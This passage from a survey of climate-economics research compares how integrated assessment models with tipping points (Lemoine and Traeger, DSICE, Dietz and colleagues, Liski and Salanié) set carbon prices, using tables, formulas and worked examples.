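The first is the differential welfare impact. Emissions lower welfare in both worlds, but perhaps by more after tipping, and the planner will be in that world with probability h. The second is the marginal hazard effect, which is the extra chance of tipping that the tonne causes, multiplied by the planner's total loss from tipping. If the planner could not affect the hazard, as in the simplest fishery model of Polasky and colleagues, only the first term would remain.

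The differential welfare impact can also favour more of the risky activity. Lemoine and Traeger give the example of a heavily indebted country that might tip into a debt crisis. Each extra euro it borrows makes the crisis more likely, which is a reason to stop. But if the country expects its creditors to write off part of the debt in a crisis, it also has a reason to keep borrowing, because the extra euro would cost it less if the crisis happened than if it didn't.

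In the climate model, this year's differential welfare impact is too small to show up in Lemoine and Traeger's plot of the tax's components. This year's marginal hazard effect is larger, but the biggest contribution comes from tipping in later years. Emissions today change the odds of tipping at every later step, and V₀ already includes those odds. Inertia explains this order, because a tonne emitted this year barely changes next year's temperature but adds to warming for decades.

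Wiskich (2024), in *Social Costs of Methane and Carbon Dioxide in a Tipping Climate*, works out what this implies for a threshold that only new record temperatures can trigger. Suppose one year before the temperature peak is slightly warmer than it would have been. The chance of tipping in that year rises, but the chance in the following year falls by the same amount, because less of the following year's warming is above the previous record. The event may come a year earlier, but only a higher peak makes it more likely overall.

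So the earlier a tonne's warming comes relative to the peak, the less of its harm comes from adding to the risk. Wiskich finds that the initial carbon price is lower if the peak is further away. In Lemoine and Traeger's runs without a threshold, warming peaks in 2187, so much of the planner's gain from a lower peak is well over a century away. This helps explain why the early tax rises only modestly and the effect grows later.

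### The size of the effect

In the 2012 working paper, the 2015 tax rises by a factor of up to 1.4, from about $10 per tonne to $14. This increases abatement by only about 20%, because the cost of abatement in this model rises as the share abated to the power 2.8. With B at 3°C, which brings the threshold closer and makes each step more dangerous, the tax reaches $16.50.

The starting figure of $10 depends partly on how often the planner can change policy. Standard DICE allows a change once every ten years, and switching to yearly decisions lowers the 2015 tax by about $4, as much as the severe sink event adds. If the event still added $4 to the higher starting point of about $14, the jump would be a factor of about 1.3.

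By the end of the path, the difference is easier to see.

| Possible event | Peak warming | Peak carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Chance of tipping before the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None considered | 3.3°C | 637 | 73% |
| Climate sensitivity rises to 4°C | 3.0°C | 592 | 64% |
| Climate sensitivity rises to 6°C | 2.8°C | 560 | 58% |
| Sinks weaken by 25% | 3.2°C | 617 | 70% |
| Sinks weaken by 75% | 3.0°C | 588 | 64% |

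The last column comes from the hazard formula, with warming starting at 0.73°C and B at 4.27°C. Its first entry is the risk that a planner would run by ignoring a threshold that does exist. The peak temperatures assume the best case, in which the planet reaches them without tipping. Even a planner who fears a doubling of the climate sensitivity accepts a more than one-in-two chance of tipping. With B at 3°C, the planner lets warming peak just above 2.5°C, which means a chance of nearly four in five. As in McInerney and Keller's model, the best policy reduces the risk where doing so costs little and accepts the rest.

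The threshold also raises the tax by a larger proportion later in the century. If tipping raises climate sensitivity, the proportional effect is largest shortly after 2100, because tipping does more damage as carbon dioxide builds up. If tipping weakens carbon sinks, the effect is largest shortly after 2050, because weaker sinks do damage even at a low concentration. Since the threshold makes policy only slightly stricter in the first decade, the 2015 tax understates how much the threshold changes total emissions.

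In the published 2014 article, Lemoine and Traeger still report both main results, that possible tipping events lower peak warming by up to 0.5°C and raise the tax more strongly over time. The estimated increase in the near-term tax fell between versions. It was 50% in the first version to circulate, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2011), and up to 45% in the 2012 abstract. Wiskich puts the increase in the 2014 article at 25% to 40%. Gerlagh and Liski describe that article's initial carbon price as relatively insensitive to tipping.

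Accounts differ on why the tax rises. Wiskich writes that only a small part of the 2014 increase comes from the planner's influence on the hazard, while the 2012 paper concludes that this influence is often the main effect. The two claims may cover different periods. This year's hazard contributes little compared with the hazards of all later years, so an estimate of the planner's influence that covers only this year would miss most of it.

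These taxes combine the effect of having a threshold with the effect of not knowing where it is. In the 2011 version, Lemoine and Traeger find that a planner who knows exactly where the threshold is never crosses it if it is at 2.5°C or higher. In the 2012 version, a planner who knows only that the threshold averages 2.5°C lets warming peak at 2.8°C or more. The comparison is rough because the 2011 model leaves out the delay in warming, but it suggests that uncertainty about the threshold leads to more warming in the long run, even though a possible threshold calls for a higher tax than no threshold would. That fits what Keller, Bolker and Bradford found for near-term abatement.

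### Disliking unclear probabilities

Nobody has good grounds for saying that every temperature up to 4.27°C is equally likely to be the threshold. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, as distinct from risk with well-measured odds, such as yearly swings in temperature. Many people dislike ambiguity more than risk, and it seems natural that a planner who shares this dislike would be much more careful.

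Lemoine and Traeger test this by changing how the planner averages V₀ and V₁. Before averaging, the planner passes both values through a curved function that makes the bad outcome count for more, and afterwards converts the result back. If the hazard is small, this multiplies the marginal hazard effect by roughly

1 + ½A(V₀ − V₁),

where A measures how strongly the planner dislikes unclear probabilities. The correction is large only if the dislike is strong and tipping is very costly.

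Lemoine and Traeger measure a planner's dislike of unclear probabilities on a scale from 2, for a planner who treats them like any other probabilities, to 100, which they call extreme. For events of medium severity, going from 2 to 100 raises the 2015 tax by 6%. It raises the 2050 tax by 12% if the event increases climate sensitivity and by 7% if it weakens carbon sinks. The planner's choice of upper bound, B, has a larger effect. Lowering it from 4.27°C to 3°C raises the 2015 tax by about 18% for the severe sink event.

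The dislike could even reduce precaution. When the hazard is large, the planner will probably end up in the bad outcome anyway, and money spent on slightly improving the odds won't be available then. Yearly climate hazards are too small for this effect to dominate. *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016), a separate article, also finds that the dislike raises the carbon tax only slightly.

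### Stopping at the edge of the safe region

The idea that temperatures already reached are safe goes back to Tsur and Zemel, who used it in a 1996 article on global warming risks. Their model has no inertia, so society controls the dangerous quantity directly and can stop it at whatever level it chooses.

It often makes sense to stop at the edge of the safe region, because the cost of emissions jumps there. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $20 of ordinary damage, that any tonne which pushes the temperature to a new record adds $15 of tipping risk, and that avoiding a tonne costs $30. The planner then holds the temperature at its current record. Emitting one more tonne would save $30 but do $35 of harm. Cutting one more tonne would cost $30 and prevent only $20 of harm, because a constant temperature already carries no tipping risk.

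As technology improves, the cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions may fall from $30 to $21 without the planner lowering the temperature. Once the cost falls below $20, ordinary damages alone justify more abatement, and the temperature begins to fall. When Lemoine and Traeger remove the warming delay from their model, the planner keeps the temperature at the highest safe level for most of the next century.

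The plateau disappears once the delay is put back into the model. The ocean takes decades to warm, so the temperature keeps rising after the carbon dioxide concentration levels off. In the run without a threshold, the concentration peaks in 2163 and the temperature in 2187. By the time the temperature stops rising, the concentration is already falling, and the planet would start to cool unless the planner let emissions rise again by just the right amount each year. Lemoine and Traeger find that this is usually not worth doing. The jump in cost at the edge is also smaller, because a tonne emitted this year has little effect on next year's temperature.

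The delay also affects safety. In the model without inertia, the planner can stop warming at once, at a temperature already known to be safe. With inertia, today's concentration may already commit the planet to a higher, untested temperature. To stop at a given temperature, the planner must then act well before reaching it.

Wiskich found a plateau even with inertia. In his main run, warming stays at about 1.3°C from 2110 to 2230, and emissions rebound in the way Lemoine and Traeger thought was rarely worthwhile. He builds on a simpler climate-economy model than DICE, and two differences probably matter most. The effect of a burst of emissions on temperature peaks after only about 20 years, so the planner has better control. The tipping event is also far worse, increasing damages more than thirtyfold, whereas a doubling of the climate sensitivity multiplies them by four. This makes it worth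 a good deal of effort to stay just inside the safe region. Inertia therefore weakens the case for a plateau but does not rule one out.

The result in his model also depends heavily on the shape of the hazard. If the chance of having tipped rises with the square of warming instead of linearly, the first increments of warming are less dangerous, and the initial tax is roughly half as high. Most of the early tax in his main run comes from the planner's influence on the hazard.

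### A climate that changes overnight

In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the climate sensitivity doubles, or the carbon sinks fail, in the year the threshold is crossed. This is perhaps the model's least realistic feature, because real ice sheets, soils and forests take decades or centuries to respond. The planner also notices immediately that the threshold has been crossed, although a slow change could go undetected for years.

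Lemoine and Traeger concede that their events are extreme cases, but say that climate science gave no clear guidance on how to model a tipping event. They therefore built two common accounts of tipping into DICE's simple climate model to see how each would affect policy. Tipping changes the modeled climate system immediately, but temperature responds slowly. With their parameters, a jump in climate sensitivity from 3°C to 6°C at 2.5°C of warming adds only about 0.05°C in the first year. The rest of the added warming follows over decades, which leaves the planner some time to respond.

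That answers part of the objection, but the timing of the damage still matters because later losses count for less. In the 2024 paper, Wiskich models a tipping event that has no effect for fifty years and then builds to its full effect over the next fifty. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, this cuts the part of the carbon price due to tipping to about a third of what it would be for an immediate loss. The fraction may differ for a change in climate sensitivity, because his event takes a fixed share of output and does not alter the climate. Still, an early tax calculated for sudden events is probably too high for slow ones of the same eventual size.

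Considering only one event at a time has the opposite effect. Faster warming after one event could set off another, so Lemoine and Traeger let three kinds of event interact in a 2014 draft.

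## Tipping as a yearly chance: the models of Cai, Lontzek and colleagues

The economists Yongyang Cai, Thomas Lontzek and Kenneth Judd, working with the climate scientist Timothy Lenton, treat tipping as a random event rather than the crossing of a fixed threshold. Their model is DSICE, a hazard-rate version of DICE in which the yearly chance of a tipping event grows with that year's temperature. Random swings in weather and currents might set off a collapse in one warm decade but not in another equally warm one.

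The DSICE planner already knows the yearly chance of tipping at every temperature and can learn only whether the event has begun. The higher carbon price in DSICE therefore comes from the planner's ability to lower that chance in every future year, which delays the event. It can't come from a fear of crossing a threshold before learning where it is, a risk that Lemoine and Traeger's planner does face.

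### From expert judgement to a yearly chance

*Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points indicates the need for strict climate policy* (Lontzek, Cai and colleagues, 2015) bases the chance of tipping on a survey of 52 climate experts, who estimated how likely various tipping events were to begin by 2200 under three ranges of future temperature. The paper uses five of these events: a reorganisation of the Atlantic overturning circulation, unstoppable loss of Greenland's ice, break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon forest, and stronger El Niño swings in the Pacific.

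For the middle range, which reaches about 3°C above the temperature of 2000 by 2200, the experts' probabilities that at least one event would begin ran from 37% to 100%. Lontzek and colleagues trimmed the top of this range and took the midpoint, about 64%. If each degree adds b to the hazard, the chance that the event has begun by a given date is

1 − exp(−b × degree-years),

where two degrees of warming for ten years count as twenty degree-years. A chance of 64% requires b × degree-years to be about 1.02. Two centuries at an average of roughly 2°C make 400 degree-years, so b is about 0.0025. The hazard is therefore 0.25% a year at one degree and 0.5% a year at two. The model counts degrees from 1°C above the temperature of 1900, and below that level the hazard is zero.

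The average expert's answers for the hottest range imply the same 0.25%, and those for the coolest 0.3%. Lontzek and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts were consistent. But the experts differed a lot from one another. For the coolest range, the implied figure runs from 0.1% for the optimists to 0.53% for the pessimists.

We can't tell from these answers whether the real climate has fixed thresholds. Lontzek and colleagues accept that some of the experts may have had thresholds in mind, and point out that a hazard rate describes such beliefs equally well as long as the temperature keeps rising. They chose the hazard rate partly because real temperatures fall in some years, and an unknown-threshold model rules out tipping in any year cooler than the one before.

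The choice of model matters once policy stops the warming. If the temperature settles at a level where the hazard is 0.5% a year, the chance of tipping over the next century is 39%, compared with zero in an unknown-threshold model.

### What a lower yearly chance is worth

The default event in the 2015 paper takes away 10% of world output for good, and the loss builds up steadily over 50 years. To see what avoiding it is worth, suppose for simplicity that the whole loss arrives at once, the hazard h is constant, and the planner discounts a loss of a fixed share of output at 2% a year after allowing for growth. The expected loss, measured in years of today's output, is

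(10% / 2%) × h / (h + 2%).

This comes to 1.0 year of output with a hazard of 0.5% a year, and 0.56 with a hazard of 0.25%. Halving the hazard is therefore worth 0.44 of a year's output, although the event will almost certainly happen eventually in both cases. If the loss builds up over 50 years, every figure falls by a little over a third.

In the full model, the possibility of tipping raises the 2005 carbon price by about half, from $36.7 to $55.6 per tonne of carbon. A tonne of carbon forms 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so this is a rise from $10 to about $15 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Abatement rises by only about a quarter.

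The stricter policy delays the expected date of the event by 20 years, from 2214 to 2234. Even with this policy, the chance that the event has begun is 13.5% by 2100 and 48% by 2200. Once the event begins, nobody can prevent it any more, so the price drops sharply.

Lontzek and colleagues ran 32 combinations of hazard, final loss and speed. Doubling the final loss roughly doubles the amount added to the carbon price, while a slower event adds less. If the event has a hazard of 0.45% a year per degree and cuts output by 20% over only five years, the price more than triples. Raising the loss to 30% takes the price to about $280 per tonne of carbon, 7.6 times what it would be without the event, even with DICE's ordinary preferences.

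### How far the extra price is an insurance premium

The amount added to the carbon price for tipping starts at $19 per tonne of carbon in 2005 and grows by 0.81% a year until 2100, about half the 1.68% growth rate of the baseline price. The ratio of the price with tipping to the baseline price therefore falls over the century, from 1.5 to about 1.2. In Lemoine and Traeger's runs, this ratio rose for several decades.

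The type of model probably explains part of this contrast. In Wiskich's unknown-threshold model, a slightly warmer year before the peak mostly brings the event forward. In DSICE, nothing offsets the extra risk of a warm year, so warming in the next few decades adds more to the risk and the planner has more reason to limit it early.

Lontzek and colleagues compare the added price to an insurance premium. People pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because it protects them from the worst outcome. Abatement likewise raises expected output and makes future output less uncertain, so the planner is willing to pay more for it than the expected damage alone would justify. Lontzek and colleagues conclude that society should discount the damage from tipping at a low rate, and that the attitudes to risk seen in markets can justify a strict policy without any moral claim about future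 generations.

The direction of the comparison is right, but the premium is probably small. With the model's risk aversion of 2, a planner facing an even chance of losing 10% of consumption would give up 5.26% to avoid the gamble. The expected loss is 5%, so the premium is about a twentieth of the expected loss.

A simpler reason the added price grows more slowly than the baseline price is that each further degree of warming adds the same 0.25% to the hazard, however warm the planet already is. Ordinary damage in DICE rises with the square of warming, so each further degree does more damage than the last, and the baseline price rises as the planet warms. If the typical tonne emitted in 2100 does its damage at twice the temperature of a tonne emitted in 2005, this alone adds about 0.7% a year to the growth of the baseline price, which is most of the gap between the two growth rates. This explanation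 also fits a test in the 2015 paper, in which Lontzek and colleagues left out the random event and made ordinary damage rise more steeply with temperature. The added price then grew faster than the baseline price.

*Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend Off Climate Catastrophes* (2018) shows that the planner should adjust the economy's capital stock to prepare for tipping, in addition to taxing carbon. It separates the optimal carbon tax into the usual social cost of gradual damage and an extra part that curbs the risk of tipping.

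### Losses that extra income cannot replace

A tipping event can destroy things that people value but don't pay for, such as a reef or a forest, and more income may not make up for the loss. *Environmental tipping points significantly affect the cost−benefit assessment of climate policies* (Cai, Judd and colleagues, 2015) adds these non-market goods to DSICE. In the model, a tipping event destroys 5% of them. Their total value at the start is about a tenth of the value of the market goods people consume.

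| Setting | Initial price per tonne of carbon |
|---|---|
| Annual version of DICE | $37 |
| Non-market goods hard to replace, no tipping event | $45 |
| Tipping event destroys 5% of non-market goods | $75 |
| Tipping event destroys 5% of both kinds of goods | $154 |

The possible loss of non-market goods raises the price by two-thirds, and the possible loss of both market and non-market goods more than triples it. Most of the non-market effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of good can replace another. Cai and colleagues set it at 0.5, which means replacement is difficult. If they set it at 1, as DICE implicitly does, the non-market event raises the price by only one dollar, from $37 to $38. If they set it at 0.4, the price reaches $342.

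Economic growth makes the result this sensitive. With an elasticity of 0.5 and Cai and colleagues' other settings, losing 5% of non-market goods today is about as bad as losing 1% of consumption. Once consumption has grown fivefold while the amount of nature has stayed the same, the same loss is as bad as losing 5% of consumption. At an elasticity of 1, it is never worse than losing about 0.1% of consumption. Researchers have little evidence on the true elasticity, and Cai and colleagues took 0.5 from an earlier theoretical study.

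They also describe their results as a numerical illustration rather than a prediction. The hazard in this paper reaches 5% a year at 4°C, nearly seven times as much per degree as in the calibration from expert answers. The loss is also immediate. Part of the tripling therefore comes from the event being more likely and faster. The narrower finding, that losing irreplaceable things can matter far more than their small share of the economy suggests, doesn't depend on the exact hazard.

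### Five events and a price nearly eight times higher

*Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016) gives each of the five events its own hazard, speed and final loss. One event can also raise or lower the hazard of another.

| Event | Yearly chance per degree above 1°C | Years to full effect | Final loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
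| Atlantic circulation reorganises | 0.063% | 50 | 15% |
| Greenland ice sheet melts | 0.188% | 1,500 | 10% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet collapses | 0.104% | 500 | 5% |
| Amazon rainforest dies back | 0.163% | 50 | 5% |
| El Niño becomes more persistent | 0.053% | 50 | 10% |

The five hazards add up to about 0.57% a year per degree of warming, more than twice the figure in the 2015 paper. If all five events occurred, they would reduce output by 38%, but the full loss would take over a thousand years to develop. The expected loss from tipping is only 0.53% of output in 2100 and 1.89% in 2200.

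When the model includes these tipping events and the planner's new preferences, the 2010 carbon price rises from $15 to $116 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The planner immediately cuts about 56% of emissions instead of 18%, and cuts all of them by 2050. Abatement is initially only 3.1 times higher, although the price is 7.7 times higher. Warming levels off at about 1.4°C by 2100, whereas it approaches 3°C in the baseline run, which has no tipping events and uses the old preferences. The chance that at least one tipping event begins by 2100 is 11%, compared with 46% at the baseline run's temperatures.

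Cai and colleagues point out several weaknesses in DICE. It lets a government go from cutting almost no emissions to cutting more than half in a single year, although real power stations last for decades. It also assumes that abatement is fairly cheap and that the ocean absorbs more carbon than it really does. Both assumptions make stopping the warming look easier than it is.

Cai and colleagues call the final losses the most debatable part of their set-up, because hardly any estimates exist. Varying the losses and speeds together moves the price between $50 and $166. Keller and colleagues assume that a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would reduce output by at most 3%, while Cai and colleagues assume 15%. They considered the 25% to 30% used in older work with DICE, but decided that it would make the combined loss excessive.

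### What the new preferences do

Suppose a household must choose between a safe income of 95 and a gamble with equal chances of 90 and 110. The gamble pays more on average, so a household that takes the safe income is averse to risk. Now suppose the household knows for certain that it will earn 90 this year and 110 next year, and it can pay to borrow to even out its consumption. How much it will pay depends on how much it dislikes uneven consumption over time.

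These are different attitudes, but standard DICE uses one number, 1.45, for both. Cai and colleagues instead use Epstein-Zin preferences, which have a separate number for each. They raise risk aversion from 1.45 to 3.066 and the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the planner accepts uneven consumption over time, from 0.69 to 1.5.

The elasticity matters because the economy is growing. A planner who dislikes unevenness is reluctant to make today's people pay for the benefit of richer people later. Without risk, the planner discounts future consumption at the rate

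r = ρ + g / elasticity,

where ρ is the discount rate on well-being and g is the growth of consumption per person. With ρ at 1.5% and g at 2%, the rate is 4.4% in standard DICE and about 2.8% with the new preferences. A dollar of damage a century from now then counts for about 6 cents today instead of 1.3.

Cai and colleagues report enough runs to separate the effects.

| Preferences | Price without tipping events | Price with five events | Ratio |
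|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DICE | $15 | $28 | 1.9 |
| Higher elasticity, low risk aversion | $36 | $104 | 2.9 |
| Higher elasticity, higher risk aversion | $36 | $116 | 3.2 |

Tipping events alone add $13 to the price and the new preferences alone add $21, but together they add $101. About two-thirds of that increase therefore appears only when both changes are present. Damage from tipping arrives late, so its effect on the price grows the most when the planner gives more weight to the distant future.

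Higher risk aversion explains little of this price increase. Without tipping events the run contains no risk, so the whole increase from $15 to $36 comes from the higher elasticity. With tipping events, the higher elasticity raises the price from $28 to $104, and raising risk aversion from 0.67 to 3.066 adds the remaining $12. These runs seem to contradict Cai and colleagues' statement that the decision to avert tipping "depends crucially on a relatively high risk aversion". Raising risk aversion to an extreme value of 10 brings the price to $146, while raising the elasticity from 1.5 to 2 instead brings it to $151.

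The nearly eightfold rise in the price thus depends largely on how the future is valued. Cai and colleagues defend their elasticity with data on shareholders and models of asset returns. This evidence may show how investors trade off their own consumption over time, but it doesn't settle how much a government should care about people alive in 2150, which is partly an ethical question. Tipping also accounts for only part of the rise. A government that already uses the new preferences starts at $36, and tipping multiplies that price by 3.2.

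### A different model with nearly the same ratio

Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes*, put three interacting events into their own model, each with an unknown threshold. Two come from their earlier work, and the third directly increases economic damage. Their draft, *Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (2014), had already set out all three. In the 2016 paper, accounting for the three events together nearly doubles today's optimal tax, lowers peak warming by about 1°C, and raises the cost of waiting until mid-century to adopt the best policy by nearly 150%.

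In Lemoine and Traeger's results, emissions keep growing past mid-century and warming peaks just under 3°C. Cai and colleagues describe this as a very different outcome from theirs, and in policy terms it is. They attribute the difference to their more realistic tipping events together with their new preferences. But with standard DICE preferences, their five events multiply the price by 1.9, about what Lemoine and Traeger found. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the events differ in number, speed and severity. It still suggests that the preferences account for most of the difference in the early price, and that the choice between a yearly hazard and an unknown threshold accounts for little of it.

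### The cost of a tonne on a path nobody chose

Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) report a much lower figure in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*. They found 52 papers that model the economic effects of climate tipping, kept the 21 with some basis in geophysics, and built replicas of the tipping models into one larger model that covers eight tipping points. In the main version, these raise the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, by 24.5%, from $52.03 to $64.80.

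Methane from the sea floor accounts for 13.1 percentage points of this and thawing permafrost for 8.4. The Greenland ice sheet adds 1.8 and the West Antarctic ice sheet 2.9. A slowdown of the Atlantic circulation, the costliest event in DSICE, lowers the figure by 1.4%. This is because the slowdown slows harmful warming in some countries, and the replicated model includes only effects on temperature.

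The cost rises far more in some runs than it does on average. When Dietz and colleagues also vary the science, the emissions and the economics, the average increase is 42.8%, and in about 10% of runs the cost at least doubles. Risk aversion matters more here than in DSICE. When it is set high, the average increase in the main version is 58.2% but the median is 22.0%, so a few very bad runs account for most of the difference.

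These percentages do not measure a near-term hedge, because nobody in the model chooses how much to abate. Dietz and colleagues take future emissions from a standard scenario, run the model twice, adding a small amount of carbon dioxide in 2020 to one of the runs, and compare welfare. Suppose a tonne does $60 of harm if nothing is abated, and the harm falls by 20 cents for each percentage point of emissions abated. If abating the last tonne costs $1 for each percentage point already abated, the best policy abates 50%, where the harm from a tonne and the cost of abating it are both $50. Their method would give $60, which is correct for the path without abatement, but a planner who could choose the best policy would set the price at $50.

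The models also assume different preferences. Dietz and colleagues' main version corresponds to an intertemporal elasticity of 0.67, close to standard DICE and far from the 1.5 in the 2016 paper. The closest comparison with their 24.5% is therefore the move from $15 to $28, an increase of almost 90%. The remaining gap is large, and much of it probably comes from the losses assigned to each event. Dietz and colleagues count only the channels that somebody has modelled and treat the rest as zero. In their model, for example, Amazon dieback does no harm beyond releasing carbon, and it adds only 0.1%. Cai and colleagues assign each event a round figure meant to cover all its losses.

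### The dispute over the 2021 estimates

Dietz and colleagues also estimated that tipping points reduce consumption by about 1% at 3°C of warming and 1.4% at 6°C. In *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2022) dispute the 6°C estimate. Timothy Lenton also co-wrote the DSICE papers. The Earth was last 6°C warmer about 40 million years ago, in the Eocene, and Keen and colleagues argue that such a small loss is implausible in a world so different from today's.

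In *Reply to Keen et al*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) answered that the 1.4% is only the extra damage from tipping points, on top of much larger damage from warming itself. They agreed that their numbers are probably too low and repeated the original paper's reasons, which include missing tipping points, missing links between them and missing kinds of harm. They also objected that most of the criticism concerned non-market damage, which they had left out of most of their analysis because it is so hard to estimate.

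In their reply, Dietz and colleagues clarify what the number measures, but an extra loss of 1.4% at 6°C still looks small given how much the models leave out. Higher damage, though, can either raise or lower the percentage that tipping points add to the social cost of a tonne of emissions. If ordinary warming is also worse than the models assume, the cost rises with and without tipping points, and the percentage may hardly change. When Dietz and colleagues added an estimate of non-market damage, it rose only from 24.5% to 26.9%. Their results change far more if they assume that warming permanently slows economic growth instead of only lowering output each year. The social cost then reaches thousands of dollars and tipping points add 87%, but they write in their reply that the latest evidence doesn't support this assumption.

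More recently, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) objected to the idea of a tipping point itself. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, they argue that the term oversimplifies many different kinds of change and conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for action. The 2021 synthesis partly supports the first point. Permafrost, the second-largest contributor, thaws gradually in the models that Dietz and colleagues combined, so a planner has no sudden event to prevent.

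### What the planner does after the first event

In DSICE, the planner revises the carbon price as tipping events begin. If the Greenland ice sheet starts to melt irreversibly, fresh water flows into the North Atlantic, and the hazard that the Atlantic circulation will collapse rises to about 2.6 times its earlier level. The carbon price then jumps, because the most damaging event has become more likely and is still avoidable. If the circulation collapses next, the price falls steeply. A change in El Niño triples the hazard of Amazon dieback, which raises the price slightly.

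These links strongly affect individual runs but have little effect on the first year's policy. Without them, the initial price would be $109 instead of $116. The difference is small because the links matter only after one event has begun, which is unlikely this century under the best policy, and because some of them make another event less likely.

Like Lemoine and Traeger's planner, the DSICE planner notices each event as soon as it begins, even though the ice sheets take centuries to do their full damage. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet may already be in irreversible retreat. In their model, a collapse already under way would hardly change the best policy, because it has little effect on the other hazards. A real government could spend decades setting its carbon price without knowing whether the collapse had begun.

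## When the catastrophe may already be under way: Liski and Salanié

Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, forthcoming in the *Review of Economic Studies*, study a planner who, unlike planners in the earlier models, can't tell whether society has already crossed the threshold. In their model, crossing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe that occurs after a random delay, and the planner sees no sign of it until then. The Greenland ice sheet, for example, may have passed its critical temperature in the 1970s or may still be below it, and we can't tell which from the lack of a dramatic melt so far.

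The absence of a catastrophe so far therefore doesn't prove that the present level is safe, although it would in an unknown-threshold model. But the longer a society stays at one level without a catastrophe, the less likely it is that one is on its way. In a hazard-rate model, years without a catastrophe provide no such evidence.

### What the planner can still do after a crossing

Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on thin ice. After the first crack, the skater can still turn back. When the ice breaks, the damage depends on how far the skater still is from shore.

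In the model, the planner raises or lowers a stock, such as carbon dioxide in the air, at a limited speed. Once the stock has crossed the threshold, the catastrophe has the same chance α of occurring in each short period, so the average wait is 1/α. This delay comes between the crossing and the harm, whereas the inertia in Lemoine and Traeger's climate model comes between emissions and warming. After the crossing, the planner cannot cancel or postpone the catastrophe. But the loss depends on the level of the stock when the catastrophe occurs, so a planner who has lowered the stock by then may lose less.

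Liski and Salanié acknowledge that their planner cannot influence the timing of the catastrophe. Their model therefore leaves out the DSICE planner's main reason for a high carbon price.

### The legacy of the past

The planner needs to know how likely it is that a past step has already triggered the catastrophe. Liski and Salanié call this probability the legacy of the past. Let F(S) be the prior probability that the threshold lies below S, let M be the highest level the stock has reached so far, and let T(S) be the date on which it first passed S. The probability of getting to date t without a catastrophe is

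p = 1 − F(M) + ∫ e^(−α(t − T(S))) dF(S), with the integral over all S below M.

The term 1 − F(M) covers the cases in which the threshold is above anything the society has tried. The integral covers the cases in which the stock has crossed the threshold but the catastrophe has not occurred yet. A threshold that the stock passed long ago adds little to the integral, because by now the catastrophe would probably have happened. The legacy π is the integral's share of the total:

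π = 1 − (1 − F(M))/p.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and the average delay is 20 years. Two societies have just reached level 40 without a catastrophe. One climbed steadily for 100 years and the other for 10. For the slow society, the integral is 0.4 × (1 − e⁻⁵)/5 = 0.079, so the legacy is 0.079/(0.6 + 0.079), or about 12%.

| | Slow climb (100 years) | Fast climb (10 years) |
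|---|---|---|
| Prior chance of a threshold below 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Value of the integral | 0.079 | 0.315 |
| Legacy today | 12% | 34% |
| Legacy after 20 quiet years at 40 | 5% | 16% |
| Legacy after 40 quiet years at 40 | 2% | 7% |

In an unknown-threshold model without delay, the legacy would be zero for both societies. With the delay, the fast society is almost three times as likely as the slow one to have a catastrophe on its way, and it needs about 28 years at level 40 without a catastrophe before its legacy falls to what the slow society's is today.

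The steady decline depends on assuming that the catastrophe is as likely to occur in the first year after the crossing as in any later year. If an ice sheet takes at least fifty years to show any sign of collapse, the planner learns nothing from the first fifty quiet years after a crossing. Liski and Salanié chose the assumption for tractability, since it lets them summarise the whole past in the current stock, the highest stock so far and the legacy.

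### Two extreme cases

At any stock level Q, let ν be the gain from adding one unit to the stock, net of ordinary damage, if no catastrophe were possible. Let D be the loss if the catastrophe occurs at Q, D′ the increase in that loss from one more unit, and ρ the chance that the threshold lies within the next unit, given that it is not below Q. At a discount rate of δ, a loss that arrives after the random delay counts for α/(α + δ) of its full size. With an average delay of 20 years (α = 0.05) and a discount rate of 3%, this is 62.5%.

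If the planner knows that no past step has triggered anything, the only danger is that the next one will. The planner should go further as long as the gain exceeds that risk, and stop at the level Q_E where

ν = α/(α + δ) × ρD.

If the planner knows that the catastrophe is coming, another step can't trigger it, but may make the loss larger. The best level to wait at is then Q_D, where

ν = α/(α + δ) × D′.

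Liski and Salanié connect these cases to the two older kinds of model. As the delay approaches zero, the legacy disappears and the stopping rule becomes ν = ρD. The result is Tsur and Zemel's interval of resting levels, which runs from that stopping level to the level a society would choose without any catastrophe. A hazard-rate model resembles the case in which the legacy is always 100%, since the catastrophe is bound to come and the planner can only prepare. DSICE resembles that case less closely because its planner can also lower the hazard.

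### When to go further, hold or retreat

A real planner is somewhere between these extremes, and the best policy depends on which of the two levels is lower.

If Q_E is below Q_D, retreating does little to reduce the loss. Liski and Salanié prove that a planner who starts below Q_E should never lower the stock. The planner should raise it and stop for good somewhere between Q_E and Q_D, at a level where

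ν = α/(α + δ) × [(1 − π)ρD + πD′].

The larger the legacy at the stopping point, the higher the stopping level. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, because a planner who thinks the catastrophe is probably coming anyway has less reason to give up income to avoid triggering it.

If Q_D is below Q_E, the loss depends strongly on the stock level when the catastrophe occurs. With a large enough legacy, the best policy is to lower the stock for a while, then raise it again as years without a catastrophe reduce the legacy. The long-run level is Q_E or the highest level already reached, whichever is higher, regardless of the legacy. This result holds for any best path that stays below the highest possible threshold and below the level the planner would choose without catastrophes. Liski and Salanié don't prove in general that a best path exists in this case, but they work one out for specific examples.

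The two societies at level 40 show how much these policies can differ. Suppose each unit of the stock is worth 1, the discount rate is 3%, and from now on the stock can move by at most one unit a year. The loss is either five times the level at which the catastrophe occurs or a fixed 120.

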